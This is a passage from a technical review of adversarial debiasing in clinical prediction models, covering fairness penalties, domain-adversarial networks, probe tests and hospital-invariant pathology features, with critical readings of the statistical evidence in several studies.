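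The effect on calibration is also unclear. Pfohl and colleagues write in one paragraph that calibration got worse and in the next that it improved. They measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), where lower is better. The score improved from 0.0143 to between 0.0136 and 0.0138. But if events were as common among the test patients as in the whole cohort (1.35%), a model that gave every patient the average risk would score about 0.0133 (0.0135 × 0.9865), which is better than all four networks. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of better calibration, because the predictions may simply have moved closer to the average.

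Debiasing for age reduced overall accuracy the most, but accuracy fell much less within each age group. The largest drop in AUROC in any one group was 0.037 (from 0.726 to 0.689, among patients aged 40 to 55), compared with 0.079 across all patients. The overall AUROC includes comparisons between old and young patients, where age is very useful because events were more than six times as common in patients over 75 as in the youngest group. Debiasing prevents the network from using age to rank an 80-year-old above a 45-year-old.

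With the race adversary, the AUROC fell for Black, White, Asian and "unknown" patients and rose slightly for Hispanic and "other" patients. For Black patients, it fell from 0.785 to 0.740. However, the test set, a random tenth of the cohort, contained only about 24 Black patients who had an event, so chance could easily explain a change of that size.

### The same target without an adversary

Part of the cost might come from the difficulty of adversarial training and not from equalized odds itself. A later comparison helps to separate the two. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, replaced the adversary with a direct penalty:

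L = L_P + λR.

In the version that targets equalized odds, R measures how much each group's predicted risks differ from those of all patients, separately for patients with and without the outcome. If R is zero, the model satisfies equalized odds at every threshold, which was also the target in the cardiovascular study. The researchers tried ten values between 0.001 and 10 for λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

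Pfohl and colleagues tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute. The records came from about 199,000 Stanford inpatients, 8.1 million people in a US insurance database and 26,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. The outcomes included death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. With few exceptions, a stronger equalized-odds penalty steadily reduced accuracy in every group, including the groups it was supposed to help. Calibration within groups generally got worse too. This suggests that much of the accuracy loss comes from equalized odds itself, although they caution that a penalty may reduce accuracy more than a method that sets a fixed limit on unfairness.

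The penalty did not always reduce the difference it targeted. In one readmission model, the strongest penalty for unequal treatment of men and women who had the outcome increased that difference from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

There were also some gains. A demographic-parity penalty raised the Stanford readmission model's AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Without a penalty, the AUROC for the other groups was between 0.71 and 0.80. Each result is an average over ten models trained on different parts of the data, so it depends less on a single training run. But Pfohl and colleagues tested all ten models on the same patients, of whom only about 45 were Black patients who returned within 30 days. The standard deviation across the ten models does not include the chance error from that small sample.

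### Later studies of race and ethnicity

Raza (2022), in *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting, Diagnosing, and Mitigating Health Disparities*, predicted readmission of diabetic patients from the records of 130 US hospitals. Adversarial debiasing reduced the average difference between groups in true and false positive rates from 0.202 to 0.042, but accuracy fell from 84.3% to 65.5%. The results come from one split of the data and don't separate race from age and gender. They also contain errors. For one competing method, the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates is 0.132 in the table but above 1.25 in the text.

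Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent result for ethnicity in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*. They used the records of 6,207 patients in one Florida health system to predict death or readmission within six months of a hospital stay for heart failure. They built separate models for the two main types of heart failure, one in which the heart pumps out an abnormally small share of its blood with each beat (reduced ejection fraction) and one in which that share is normal (preserved ejection fraction).

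The researchers measured fairness as the ratio of two groups' false negative rates. Among patients with reduced ejection fraction, the model missed Hispanic patients 1.22 times as often as White patients. Adversarial debiasing brought the ratio to 0.99. Among patients with preserved ejection fraction, the model missed Black patients 0.78 times as often as White patients. For this group, the researchers highlight Disparate Impact Remover, which changes the input data to weaken their association with the protected attribute. It moved the ratio to 0.87. They also tried Calibrated Equalized Odds, which adjusts a finished model's outputs separately for each group.

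All three methods moved the ratios closer to 1 and reduced the AUROC. Yeh and colleagues call the reduction slight and give the figures only in a supplement. The AUROC had little room to fall, since before debiasing it was only 0.60 for preserved and 0.64 for reduced ejection fraction.

A ratio close to 1 is encouraging, but several things weaken this result. The original ratio of 1.22 was already within the range of 0.80 to 1.25 that the researchers treat as acceptable. A ratio can also reach 1 because the model misses more White patients than before. The researchers also don't explain why they pair each disparity with one method. If they chose whichever method did best on the test patients, part of the gain is luck.

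They also give no confidence intervals for the ratios, and the number of Hispanic patients is uncertain because the published ethnic shares add up to 126%. For a rough idea of the uncertainty, suppose the test set contained 60 Hispanic and 200 White patients who died or returned to hospital, and the model missed 33 and 90 of them. The ratio of the miss rates would be 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.93 to 1.61. If the model had missed six fewer Hispanic patients, the ratio would be 1.

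Another study, *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (Hooman, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found wider gaps between groups with an adversary than without one. It predicted three outcomes for 33,721 intensive-care patients from their measurements and clinical notes, and compared adversarial debiasing with its own method. The table shows the average difference in error rates between groups, in percentage points, averaged over ethnicity, age and type of insurance.

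| Outcome | No debiasing | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| Stay of at least a week | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 6.9 | 15.7 |

AUROC was practically the same with and without the adversary. The figures are averages of five runs, so one unlucky run is a less likely explanation, but Hooman and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied. They also had less reason to tune a competitor's method carefully than their own. Their method reached an AUROC of 1.00 for predicting from the first day's data which patients would stay at least a week. A score that high suggests that information about the outcome had leaked into the inputs, which makes all the results for that task doubtful.

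Debiasing for one attribute can also affect another. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling*, studied 10,673 records from addiction treatment and 9,349 from patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They found that adjusting for only race or only sex could widen the gap for the other, while adjusting for both at once gave more balanced results. The cardiovascular study reports each adversary's effect only on its own target, so it is unknown whether the race adversary made the errors for men and women more or less equal.

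Wang and Yang compared their method with several others, including adversarial debiasing. As they describe it, the adversary saw only the prediction, which makes demographic parity the target, but they scored the models on equalized odds. Differences like these make it hard to compare studies. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that the evidence is enough to support the direction of several methods' effects but not to rank the methods across studies.

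### A diabetes model tested on five splits

Fairness results from a single split of the data can be misleading. Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026) show this in *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, using a public dataset of 768 women of Pima heritage, 268 of whom had diabetes. They compared a logistic regression with a small neural network that had an adversary, which was trained to predict the patient's age group from the network's internal values. Their main test set contained 154 women, 54 of whom had diabetes.

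| Age | Women with diabetes | Detected by logistic regression | Detected by adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 30 to 50 | 29 | 19 | 19 |
| Over 50 | 9 | 5 | 7 |

In the oldest group, recall (another name for the true positive rate) rose from 0.56 to 0.78. This reflects only two more women being correctly identified, since each woman changes the group's recall by 11 percentage points. The gap in recall between the best and worst groups grew from 0.10 to 0.22, because the oldest group overtook the others and recall fell in the youngest.

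The researchers then repeated the experiment on five other random splits. The average gap was 0.328 for the logistic regression and 0.303 for the adversarial network, with standard deviations of 0.281 and 0.271. The gap shrank in three splits, grew in one and stayed the same in one. If the adversary had no effect, the gap would still shrink in at least three of the four splits without a tie 31% of the time. The average improvement was 0.025, or about 0.125 in total over the five splits, and detecting one more woman in the oldest group in a single split could account for most of that total.

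Most of the gap could also be due to chance. If all three age groups had the same true recall, a test set with 16, 29 and 9 cases would still show a gap of about 0.2 on average.

The study has other flaws, most of which Yata and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the strength of debiasing using results on the test set, so the main results are probably too optimistic. They left impossible values in the data, such as a blood pressure of zero, which probably stand for missing measurements. They also compared a neural network with a logistic regression, so any difference may come from the type of model rather than the adversary. Their tuning results support this suspicion, because the network detected 64.8% of cases with the adversary switched off, the same figure they report for the final adversarial model.

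Adversarial training also did not hide age very well. The adversary still predicted the right age group for 62% of the test patients, compared with 47% for always guessing the youngest group. This study is therefore a poor test of whether debiasing works, though it clearly illustrates that a single split can show little when groups are small.

### Choosing the best of 100 runs

Results also vary with a model's random starting weights. Neufang and colleagues kept the best of 100 runs of their Alzheimer's model. Keeping only the best run can produce an impressive result even if debiasing does nothing on average.

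Suppose the measured fairness gap varies between runs in a bell-shaped pattern, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The smallest of 100 gaps will typically be about

μ − 2.5σ.

If the mean gap is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.03, the best run will have a gap of about 0.025. Someone who sees only that run would conclude that the method had removed three quarters of the gap in a typical run.

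How much of this advantage lasts depends on why the runs differ. Some may have learned fairer rules, while others may look fairer only by chance on these test patients. If each explanation accounts for half the variance, only half the advantage will carry over to new patients, and the chosen model's gap for them will be about 0.06. Choosing the best run is reasonable, since a hospital needs only one model, as long as the final test uses different patients.

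In the Alzheimer's study, even the selected run was not clearly fairer than a plain logistic regression. The ratio of women's to men's positive prediction rates was 0.997 for both models. The difference in what appears to be the true positive rate was −0.165 for the adversarial model and −0.036 for the logistic regression. The adversarial model had higher balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (88.9% compared with 85.2%), although selecting the run also inflates this figure.

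These results don't show that the adversary made detection less equal either. The test set probably contained only about 20 women with Alzheimer's disease, so each woman changes the women's true positive rate by about 0.05. The 95% interval for the logistic regression's difference ran from −0.19 to 0.13, which includes the adversarial model's figure.

### What repeated splits and intervals would show

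Developers can measure these sources of chance separately. Training from many random starts and reporting the mean and spread across all runs shows what to expect from a new run. It doesn't show how much the result depends on the test patients, because every run uses the same ones. Resampling the test patients gives a confidence interval that covers this uncertainty for a given model. Repeated splits change the training and test patients together, but the test sets partly overlap, so five splits provide less information than five new groups of patients.

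As with the COVID-19 model, the most useful interval is one for how much the gap changes from one model to the other. The diabetes study's standard deviations of about 0.27 describe only the gap for each model. The study could have shown how stable the change was by subtracting one model's gap from the other's within each of the five splits, then reporting the mean and spread of the differences.

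*Reducing demographic bias in biomedical machine learning for cancer detection* (2026) reports that, before correction for racial bias, a blood test for cancer had an AUROC of 0.75 for African American patients and 0.85 for everyone else. This difference is very uncertain because only three of the 68 African American patients (4.4%) had cancer. The 95% interval for their AUROC ran from 0.27 to 1.00, so the test could have been perfect for this group or much worse than guessing.

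Developers can also make fuller use of a small dataset through five-fold cross-validation. They divide the patients into five parts and test on each part in turn, using a model trained on the other four. Each patient is tested once, so in the diabetes data the tests would have included all 81 women over 50, instead of the 13 in the main test set. Balancing the parts by age group as well as diagnosis would also have kept the number of older women with diabetes about the same in each part.

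Even so, measuring a fairness gap precisely requires many ill patients. If the true positive rate is about 0.80 in two groups of equal size, measuring the difference to within 5 percentage points requires about 490 ill patients in each group. The cardiovascular test set, drawn from a quarter of a million people, had only about 190 White patients with an event, and fewer in every other racial group.

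## An adversary that reads the model's internal representation

In the second form of adversarial debiasing, the adversary receives the internal representation that the predictor uses to make its diagnosis, instead of the predicted risk. Developers use this form mainly for images and text, where a network condenses thousands of pixels or words into a few hundred numbers.

### One encoder and two heads

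The network has three parts. An encoder turns the patient's data into the representation, and a diagnosis head turns the representation into a risk. These two make up the predictor. The third part, the adversary, turns the same representation into a probability for each group. A gradient reversal layer, which has no weights, sits between the encoder and the adversary.

In the forward pass, the reversal layer does nothing. Both heads receive the same representation, and the training program calculates the prediction loss L_P and the adversary's loss L_A. In the backward pass, the program starts from the two losses and works back towards the input, calculating how each weight should change. The adversary's own weights change so as to lower L_A. At the reversal layer the program flips the sign of the gradient, so the encoder's weights change so as to raise L_A. With step size η and debiasing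 strength α (which most papers on this form call λ), the changes are

- encoder: −η(∇L_P − α∇L_A)
- diagnosis head: −η∇L_P
- adversary: −ηα∇L_A

where each gradient refers to that part's own weights. A single backward pass therefore trains all three parts. The encoder follows the simple loss L_P − αL_A, without the projection described earlier, so a step can still make the group easier to guess.

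For a small example, take an ill patient from hospital B whose representation is r = (0.5, 0.5). The diagnosis head adds the two numbers, and the adversary doubles the second one. Both get a score of 1, so the model gives a probability of σ(1) = 0.73 to the disease and also to hospital B. Each probability is 0.27 too low, which gives these gradients with respect to r:

- from the diagnosis head: −0.27 × (1, 1) = (−0.27, −0.27)
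- from the adversary: −0.27 × (0, 2) = (0, −0.54), which the reversal layer turns into (0, +0.54)
- in total, for α = 1: (−0.27, +0.27)

Suppose the encoder's weights change so that r moves one full step against this total, to (0.77, 0.23), and the two heads update their weights in the same step. The predicted probability of disease rises to 0.76, while that of hospital B falls to 0.64. If the reversed gradient had not reached the encoder, both would have risen to 0.85. The second number in r was useful for predicting both the disease and the hospital, so hiding the hospital made the probability of disease rise less.

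Published descriptions differ in where they apply α. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) multiplies L_A by α and uses the reversal layer only to flip the gradient's sign, so a small α also slows the adversary's learning. In an earlier version, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the reversal layer itself multiplies the gradient by −α, so a small α weakens the gradient that reaches the encoder without slowing the adversary.

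In some later papers, α appears in both the loss and the reversal layer. Zhang (2025) writes it this way in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, as do Yata and colleagues for their diabetes model. If their code follows the formulas, the adversary's gradient is scaled by α² when it reaches the encoder. That is 0.25 instead of 0.5 in the pathology study and 0.04 instead of 0.2 in the diabetes study, which might help explain why the diabetes model still revealed so much about age.

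### Domain-adversarial networks

The method was developed for a different problem. Ganin and colleagues wanted a classifier to keep working when the data change, such as when a developer has labelled film reviews but needs to classify book reviews. They called each source of data a domain, and the network a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). The adversary predicts which domain an example comes from.

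A toy test used 300 labelled points in two interlocking half-moons and 300 unlabelled points from the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. A small network with standard training misclassified some of the rotated points, while a DANN of the same size classified all the points correctly.

The motivation is a theorem about the error in a new domain. Leaving out terms for sampling error, it has the form

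error in new domain ≤ error in old domain + distance between the domains + β.

The distance measures how well a classifier can tell the domains apart, and DANN trains the model to shrink it. The last term, β, is at least the combined error of the best single rule for both domains. If no single rule works well in both, making the domains look alike won't help. The theorem also requires an adversary that can learn any rule the diagnosis head can, so a very simple adversary is a poor choice.

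Developers can use DANN for debiasing by treating the hospital or ethnic group as the domain. Because the adversary needs only the group label, a hospital could contribute scans without diagnoses. But that hospital would no longer count as held out, because its scans would have helped train the encoder.

### Hiding the group only among patients with the same diagnosis

DANN is meant to make the whole representation independent of the group. When disease rates differ between groups, this conflicts with predicting the disease, because any information about the disease is also information about the group. *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proposed a conditional version, often called CDANN, which hides the group only among patients with the same diagnosis.

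Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 10% are ill at A and 30% at B. The representation records only whether a patient's scan shows a shadow. The shadow appears in 90% of ill patients and 10% of well patients at both hospitals, so it is an equally good sign of disease at each.

| Patients | Hospital A | Hospital B | Share from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, shadow | 180 | 340 | 65% |
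| All, no shadow | 820 | 660 | 45% |
| Ill, shadow | 90 | 270 | 75% |
| Ill, no shadow | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Well, shadow | 90 | 70 | 44% |
| Well, no shadow | 810 | 630 | 44% |

DANN's adversary can use the first two rows. A patient with a shadow is more likely to come from B, so training pushes the encoder to change a useful medical feature. To make the hospitals match, the encoder could register a shadow in 160 more patients at A, at least 150 of whom are well, or drop 160 of the shadows at B, at least 90 of which are in ill patients. CDANN's adversaries compare the hospitals separately for ill patients and for well patients. Within each group, the shadow does not help identify the hospital, so the encoder can keep it.

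Li and colleagues use one adversary for each diagnosis, plus another that sees everyone. They added the last one because a diagnosis with few patients gives its own adversary little to learn from, and it may overfit. To stop this general adversary from exploiting the different disease rates, they weight each patient by

1 / (number of diagnoses × share of that diagnosis at the patient's hospital).

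In the example, an ill patient has a weight of 5 at A and 1.67 at B, while a well patient has a weight of 0.56 at A and 0.71 at B. The weighted number of patients with a shadow is then 500 at each hospital. With two possible diagnoses, the network has four classifiers, one for the diagnosis and three for the hospital. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) notes that CDANN has the advantage over DANN of not assuming that the mix of medical features is the same everywhere.

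CDANN needs a diagnosis for every training patient, so its adversaries cannot use unlabelled scans. Its protection also applies to only one diagnosis. For example, hiding the hospital among patients with the same pneumonia label does not hide it among patients with the same heart condition.

Papers sometimes fail to distinguish the two versions clearly. In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) write that their training makes the representation roughly independent of the hospital among patients with the same outcome. But the adversary in their formula does not take the outcome as an input, so it is DANN's adversary rather than CDANN's.

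### What each kind of adversary guarantees

While an adversary that sees only the predicted risk can at best make that one prediction fair, one that sees the representation can in principle limit the unfairness of every classifier that anyone later builds on that representation. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) proved this with a simple argument in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*.

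Suppose some classifier built on the representation flags 30% of group 0 and 42% of group 1, a gap of 0.12. An adversary could copy it and guess "group 1" for everyone it flags. This adversary would be right for 42% of group 1 and 70% of group 0, an average of 56%. So if b is the average for the best possible adversary, then for every classifier

gap in the share flagged ≤ 2b − 1.

The same argument applies separately to ill patients, where it limits the gap in true positive rates, and to well patients, where it limits the gap in false positive rates. For example, if the best adversary gets 56% among ill patients, no classifier built on that representation can have a gap in true positive rates above 0.12.

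Madras and colleagues consider a data owner who shares representations with others without knowing how they will use them. A hospital that shares an image encoder is in a similar position. If the developers had debiased only the original prediction, anyone who attached a new diagnosis head could bring the bias back.

This broader protection can reduce accuracy more. Suppose the representation contains the patient's race but the diagnosis head doesn't use it. An adversary that receives only the predicted risk won't push the encoder to remove race, but one that receives the representation will push it to remove race and any medical information tied to it. The prediction-based form is therefore usually the better choice for a table of vital signs and blood tests with a single outcome. The representation-based form is better suited to images and text, because developers often reuse the same encoder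 for many tasks.

Madras and colleagues also average the adversary's errors within each group and then add the averages, so a small group counts as much as a large one. This avoids the problem in the COVID-19 hospital data, where Oxford dominated the adversary's loss.

### Why a failing adversary proves little

The bound depends on the best possible adversary, but training produces a single adversary that may be far from the best. In the numerical example, the adversary initially used only the second number in the representation. The encoder could have temporarily lowered the adversary's accuracy by moving the hospital information into the first number, without removing any of it.

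The usual test is therefore to freeze the encoder, so that it can no longer dodge, and train a fresh probe on its representation.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed that an adversary's accuracy during training can understate how much demographic information remains. They trained networks on about 166,000 Twitter messages to predict whether each message had come with a happy or sad emoji, and used an adversary to hide the writer's race, which they inferred from dialect and location. Both races were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0% during training, but a fresh probe with the same design, trained and tested on the same messages, reached 56.0%. On messages that the encoder had never seen, the probe reached 59.7%.

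The adversary had removed some information, since a probe on the network without an adversary reached 64.5%. In three other combinations of task and attribute, the adversary lowered the probe's score by 2 to 8 percentage points, but the probe still reached 57% to 63%. By the argument of Madras and colleagues, if a probe reaches 59.7%, someone could build a classifier on this representation with a gap of about 0.19 between the races.

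Elazar and Goldberg tried several ways to strengthen the adversary. Making it larger did not help hide race in the emoji task. Using five adversaries cut the probe's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task at all. Raising α to 5 also left emoji prediction at chance. When they made the data unbalanced, so that race was linked to the emoji, the probe's accuracy was 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five.

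Overfitting was not the main cause, because probes also recovered the attributes from the adversary's own training data, with 58% to 64% accuracy. Rare words may be part of the explanation. The messages from which probes consistently identified the writer's race correctly contained rarer words, which the encoder had fewer chances to adjust.

### Probes in medical models

A probe can also miss information that remains in the representation. The simplest kind is linear, meaning it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Suppose r₁ and r₂ have the same sign for every patient from hospital A and opposite signs for every patient from hospital B. A linear probe may do no better than guessing, even though the sign of r₁ × r₂ always identifies the hospital. A linear probe's failure is therefore weaker evidence that the information is gone, though its success is still good evidence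 that information remains.

Linear probes are still common in medicine. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, the preprint of the chest X-ray study mentioned earlier, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used one to measure how strongly each model encoded race, sex and age. They tuned the probe on validation patients and reported its AUROC on separate test patients. Zhang and Li's linear probe identified the hospital correctly for 39.7% of patients after debiasing, compared with 72.1% after standard training. Zhang's pathology study also reports large falls in accuracy at predicting the hospital, but it describes no new probe trained after debiasing, so the model may still encode the hospital in a form its adversaries missed.

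The result a probe should give depends on the version of the method. In the two-hospital example, a probe could still identify the hospital from the internal representation 58% of the time after perfect training with CDANN. This doesn't mean the training failed, because the probe is using the fact that more patients are ill at B. To check CDANN, researchers should train separate probes for ill and well patients, or use the same weights as Li and colleagues.

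### A language model trained on clinical notes

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BERT, a language model that turns text into representations that other programs can use. BERT learns mainly by filling in hidden words. They started from a version trained on scientific papers and trained it further on notes from MIMIC-III, a database of about 2 million notes from a Boston hospital. They used adversaries in separate models to hide patients' gender, language, ethnicity or insurance type.

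They did this before choosing any medical task, hoping to release a debiased model that others could use for any purpose. They then froze each model and trained classifiers on its representations for 57 tasks, including predicting death in hospital and recognising 25 kinds of disease. For each task, they tested whether the difference between groups was statistically significant.

The gender adversary failed during training, as intended, but a newly trained probe could still predict gender with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.917 without debiasing. The number of tasks with a significant gender gap fell from 13 to 9 for true positive rates, but stayed at 20 for false positive rates and at 25 for the share flagged.

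Even the fall from 13 to 9 significant gaps is weak evidence of an improvement. With 57 tests at the usual 5% level, about three would be significant by chance, and correcting for this leaves only 6 of the original 13 significant. A gap can also stop being significant after shrinking only slightly. Accuracy stayed about the same on most tasks, though the AUROC for recognising one group of respiratory diseases from a patient's first note dropped from 0.67 to 0.60.

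The results for ethnicity were no better. The table compares true positive rates before and after debiasing. Each group's gap is the difference between its rate and the group rate furthest from it.

| Group | Tasks with a significant gap | Gaps to the group's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 8 → 7 | 3 → 5 |
| Black | 5 → 7 | 4 → 2 |
| Hispanic | 7 → 6 | 7 → 6 |
| White | 4 → 6 | 1 → 0 |
| Other | 10 → 11 | 10 → 10 |

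These counts are not corrected for the number of tests. The published table seems to have its "corrected" and "uncorrected" headings swapped, since its "corrected" figures match the uncorrected ones elsewhere in the article. After debiasing, Black patients were at a disadvantage in fewer tasks, but Asian patients were at a disadvantage in more. The corresponding rows for false positive rates can't be trusted because they partly repeat those for true positive rates.

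Zhang and colleagues suggest that their adversary, a small three-layer network, was too weak for a model as large as BERT, and that one close to BERT's size would be impractical to train. They also point out that an adversary without access to a diagnosis pushes the model toward demographic parity, which is the wrong goal when disease rates differ between groups. They propose debiasing the model later, when it is being trained for a particular task and the diagnosis is available.

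Two features of the design probably made group information harder to remove. The adversary seems to have received only the last layer of BERT's summary of each passage, whereas the medical classifiers used the last four, so group information could have reached the classifiers through the three layers that the adversary did not receive. The training goals also conflicted, because filling in a hidden "he" or "she" requires information about the patient's gender.

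Clinical language models are now much larger than BERT, so the mismatch in size between model and adversary is probably worse. Many also write text instead of producing one summary for a classifier. Zhang and colleagues warned that debiasing BERT's summary would not protect tasks that use each word's representation, such as answering questions, and the same concern applies to a model that generates its answer word by word.

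## Removing the hospital's signature from records and images

Developers who train a model to ignore which hospital its data came from usually want it to work at hospitals that supplied no training data. The model may still fail there even when the adversary does poorly at identifying the hospital, so the most useful studies tested the model at a hospital left out of training. Two studies of patient records did roughly this, but the main adversarial study of tissue images did not.

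### Patient records from new hospitals

Zhang and Li trained a model on records from three hospital systems and tested it on a fourth. It predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and deterioration within 48 hours. They combined the adversary with a second penalty, invariant risk. This penalty compares the linear diagnosis heads w that would work best at each hospital:

Σ ‖w_A − w_B‖², summed over pairs of hospitals A and B.

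The penalty is zero if the same prediction head is best at every hospital, so it favours features whose relation to the outcome is the same across hospitals.

| Training | AUROC, three training hospitals | AUROC, fourth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.865 | 0.819 |
| Invariant-risk penalty only | not reported | 0.831 |
| Adversary only | not reported | 0.834 |
| Both | 0.867 | 0.842 |

With standard training, the AUROC dropped by 0.046 between the training hospitals and the new, fourth hospital. With both the adversary and the penalty, it dropped by 0.025. The adversary accounts for only part of this improvement. It reduced the drop by 0.015 on its own and by 0.011 when added to the penalty. Calibration error at the fourth hospital also fell, from 0.055 to 0.039. After debiasing, the linear probe's accuracy was 39.7%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three hospitals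 of equal size.

This is the most direct evidence that hiding the hospital's identity can help at a new hospital, but it is limited. Zhang and Li don't name the hospitals or give confidence intervals. If the fourth hospital had 500 patients with the outcome and 4,500 without it, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.012, as large as the gain from the adversary. The error in the difference would be smaller because the models were tested on the same patients. Zhang and Li also held out only one hospital, not each of the four in turn.

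Their argument also assumes that the hospital affects what staff record but not what happens to the patient. That is doubtful for readmission, which depends partly on how early a hospital discharges people and what follow-up it offers.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, got a weaker result with an adversary. They used eICU, the US intensive-care database, and held out every hospital in the Midwest for testing. The test hospitals were all new to the model, but the experiment measures the effect of moving to a new region rather than to a single new hospital. The "oracle" in the table was trained on Midwestern data and shows roughly how well a model could do there.

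| Method | Readmission, AUROC | Next diagnoses, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.513 | 0.539 |
| DANN | 0.543 | 0.584 |
| Conditional adversary | 0.540 | 0.570 |
| Invariant risk | 0.583 | 0.592 |
| UdonCare, their own method | 0.621 | 0.618 |
| Oracle | 0.693 | 0.632 |

(The F1 score combines the share of true diagnoses that the model finds with the share of its predicted diagnoses that are right.)

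DANN closed about a sixth of the gap between standard training and the oracle for readmission, and about half of it for diagnoses. The conditional adversary, which is supposed to cope better when disease rates differ, did no better than DANN. Invariant risk minimization did better than both, whereas in Zhang and Li's study the adversary did slightly better than a similar penalty.

UdonCare groups patients by their diseases, estimates what is typical of each group, and subtracts the matching component from each patient's representation, rather than trying to hide the hospital. If its lead is real, differences in the kinds of patients hurt the model more than the hospital's signature did. But Hu and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than to tune its competitors. The baseline's AUROC of 0.513 is also oddly close to chance, since a model trained on three regions of a country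 ought to do better on a fourth. Perhaps the regions record diagnoses and treatments differently, which would matter because those codes were the model's only inputs.

### An adaptor for pathology models

Pathology foundation models strongly encode the medical centre, which makes tissue images a natural place to try an adversary. In *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, Zhang and Luber (2025) left the foundation model unchanged and trained a small network, the adaptor, on top of it. (The paper is a version of the pathology study whose loss formula appeared earlier.) The adaptor's output goes to a diagnosis head and, through a gradient reversal layer, to an adversary that predicts the hospital. This takes little compute because it avoids retraining a model with hundreds of millions of weights.

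The researchers took 20 breast cancer slides from each of four hospitals in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive. All the patients were White women aged 60 to 79, which limited how much differences between patients could reveal which hospital a slide came from. The task was to distinguish the two most common types of breast cancer. From about 40,000 patches, the researchers kept the 4,029 that another foundation model, CONCH, had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence, so these patches were unusually easy to classify.

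Zhang and Luber tested 11 encoders. A small network could identify the hospital with 57% to 92% accuracy before adversarial training and 13% to 48% afterwards. Always guessing the hospital with the most patches would be right 30% of the time. The table shows five encoders. Where two values appear, the first is from before adversarial training.

| Encoder | Accuracy at naming the hospital | F1 score for hospital, after | F1 if every patch went to one hospital | AUROC for diagnosis |
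|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 0.713 → 0.134 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.983 → 0.973 |
| UNI | 0.784 → 0.217 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.982 → 0.961 |
| TITAN | 0.567 → 0.229 | 0.092 | 0.093 | 0.983 → 0.982 |
| MUSK | 0.689 → 0.288 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.988 → 0.975 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.916 → 0.476 | 0.437 | 0.161 | 0.947 → 0.937 |

The fourth column helps check whether the adversary was assigning every patch to the same hospital. If it was, and was right for a share p of patches, its F1 score would be 2p/(1 + p) for that hospital and zero for the other three, an average of p/(2(1 + p)). The published scores for Virchow, UNI, TITAN and MUSK are very close to this average, as is the score for ResNet-50, a general image network that Zhang and Luber included for comparison. For MUSK, the adversary's AUROC was exactly 0.5 in every run, which also suggests that it gave the same answer for every patch.

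This behavior could mean either that no hospital information remained or that the adversary had stopped working while the information was still there. Distinguishing between the two requires a fresh probe. For Phikon-v2, the hospital could clearly still be identified.

Diagnostic accuracy changed little, by between −1.1 and +2.3 percentage points for the ten encoders other than CONCH. (CONCH scored 100% because it was used to choose the patches.) AUROC fell for nine of the ten, but by no more than 0.021. Canonical correlation analysis, which maps the hospitals' features into a shared space, was less selective than the adversary. For UNI, it hid the hospital about as well but cut diagnostic accuracy from 93% to 47%.

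These results come from five-fold cross-validation by slide, so all four hospitals supplied training slides and none of the tests was at a new hospital. The abstract nonetheless claims a particular benefit at unseen hospitals. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, makes a similar claim in the abstract of a conference version, without giving figures.

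### Fine-tuning the encoder on matched tissue

Most of the recent progress on hospital signatures in pathology has come from changing the encoder itself, without an adversary. Researchers usually measure it with PathoROB, a benchmark that BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, and the company Aignostics published with colleagues in June 2026. It covers about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres and uses a revised version of de Jong and colleagues' robustness index:

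RI = SO / (SO + OS).

SO counts the neighbours of each patch that have the same tissue class but come from a different centre. OS counts the neighbours that have a different tissue class but come from the same centre. Neither count includes neighbours that match the patch on both or on neither. An index of 0.5 means tissue and centre have equal influence, and 1 means only tissue matters.

The benchmark's developers tested 20 models and found robustness deficits in all of them. They also tried correcting finished representations, which reduced hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) names two of the corrections: stain normalisation, which adjusts image colours, and batch correction, which adjusts the representation. Neither uses an adversary, and Zhang and Luber's tables contain no PathoROB score, so these sources offer no direct comparison between their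 adaptor and the methods below.

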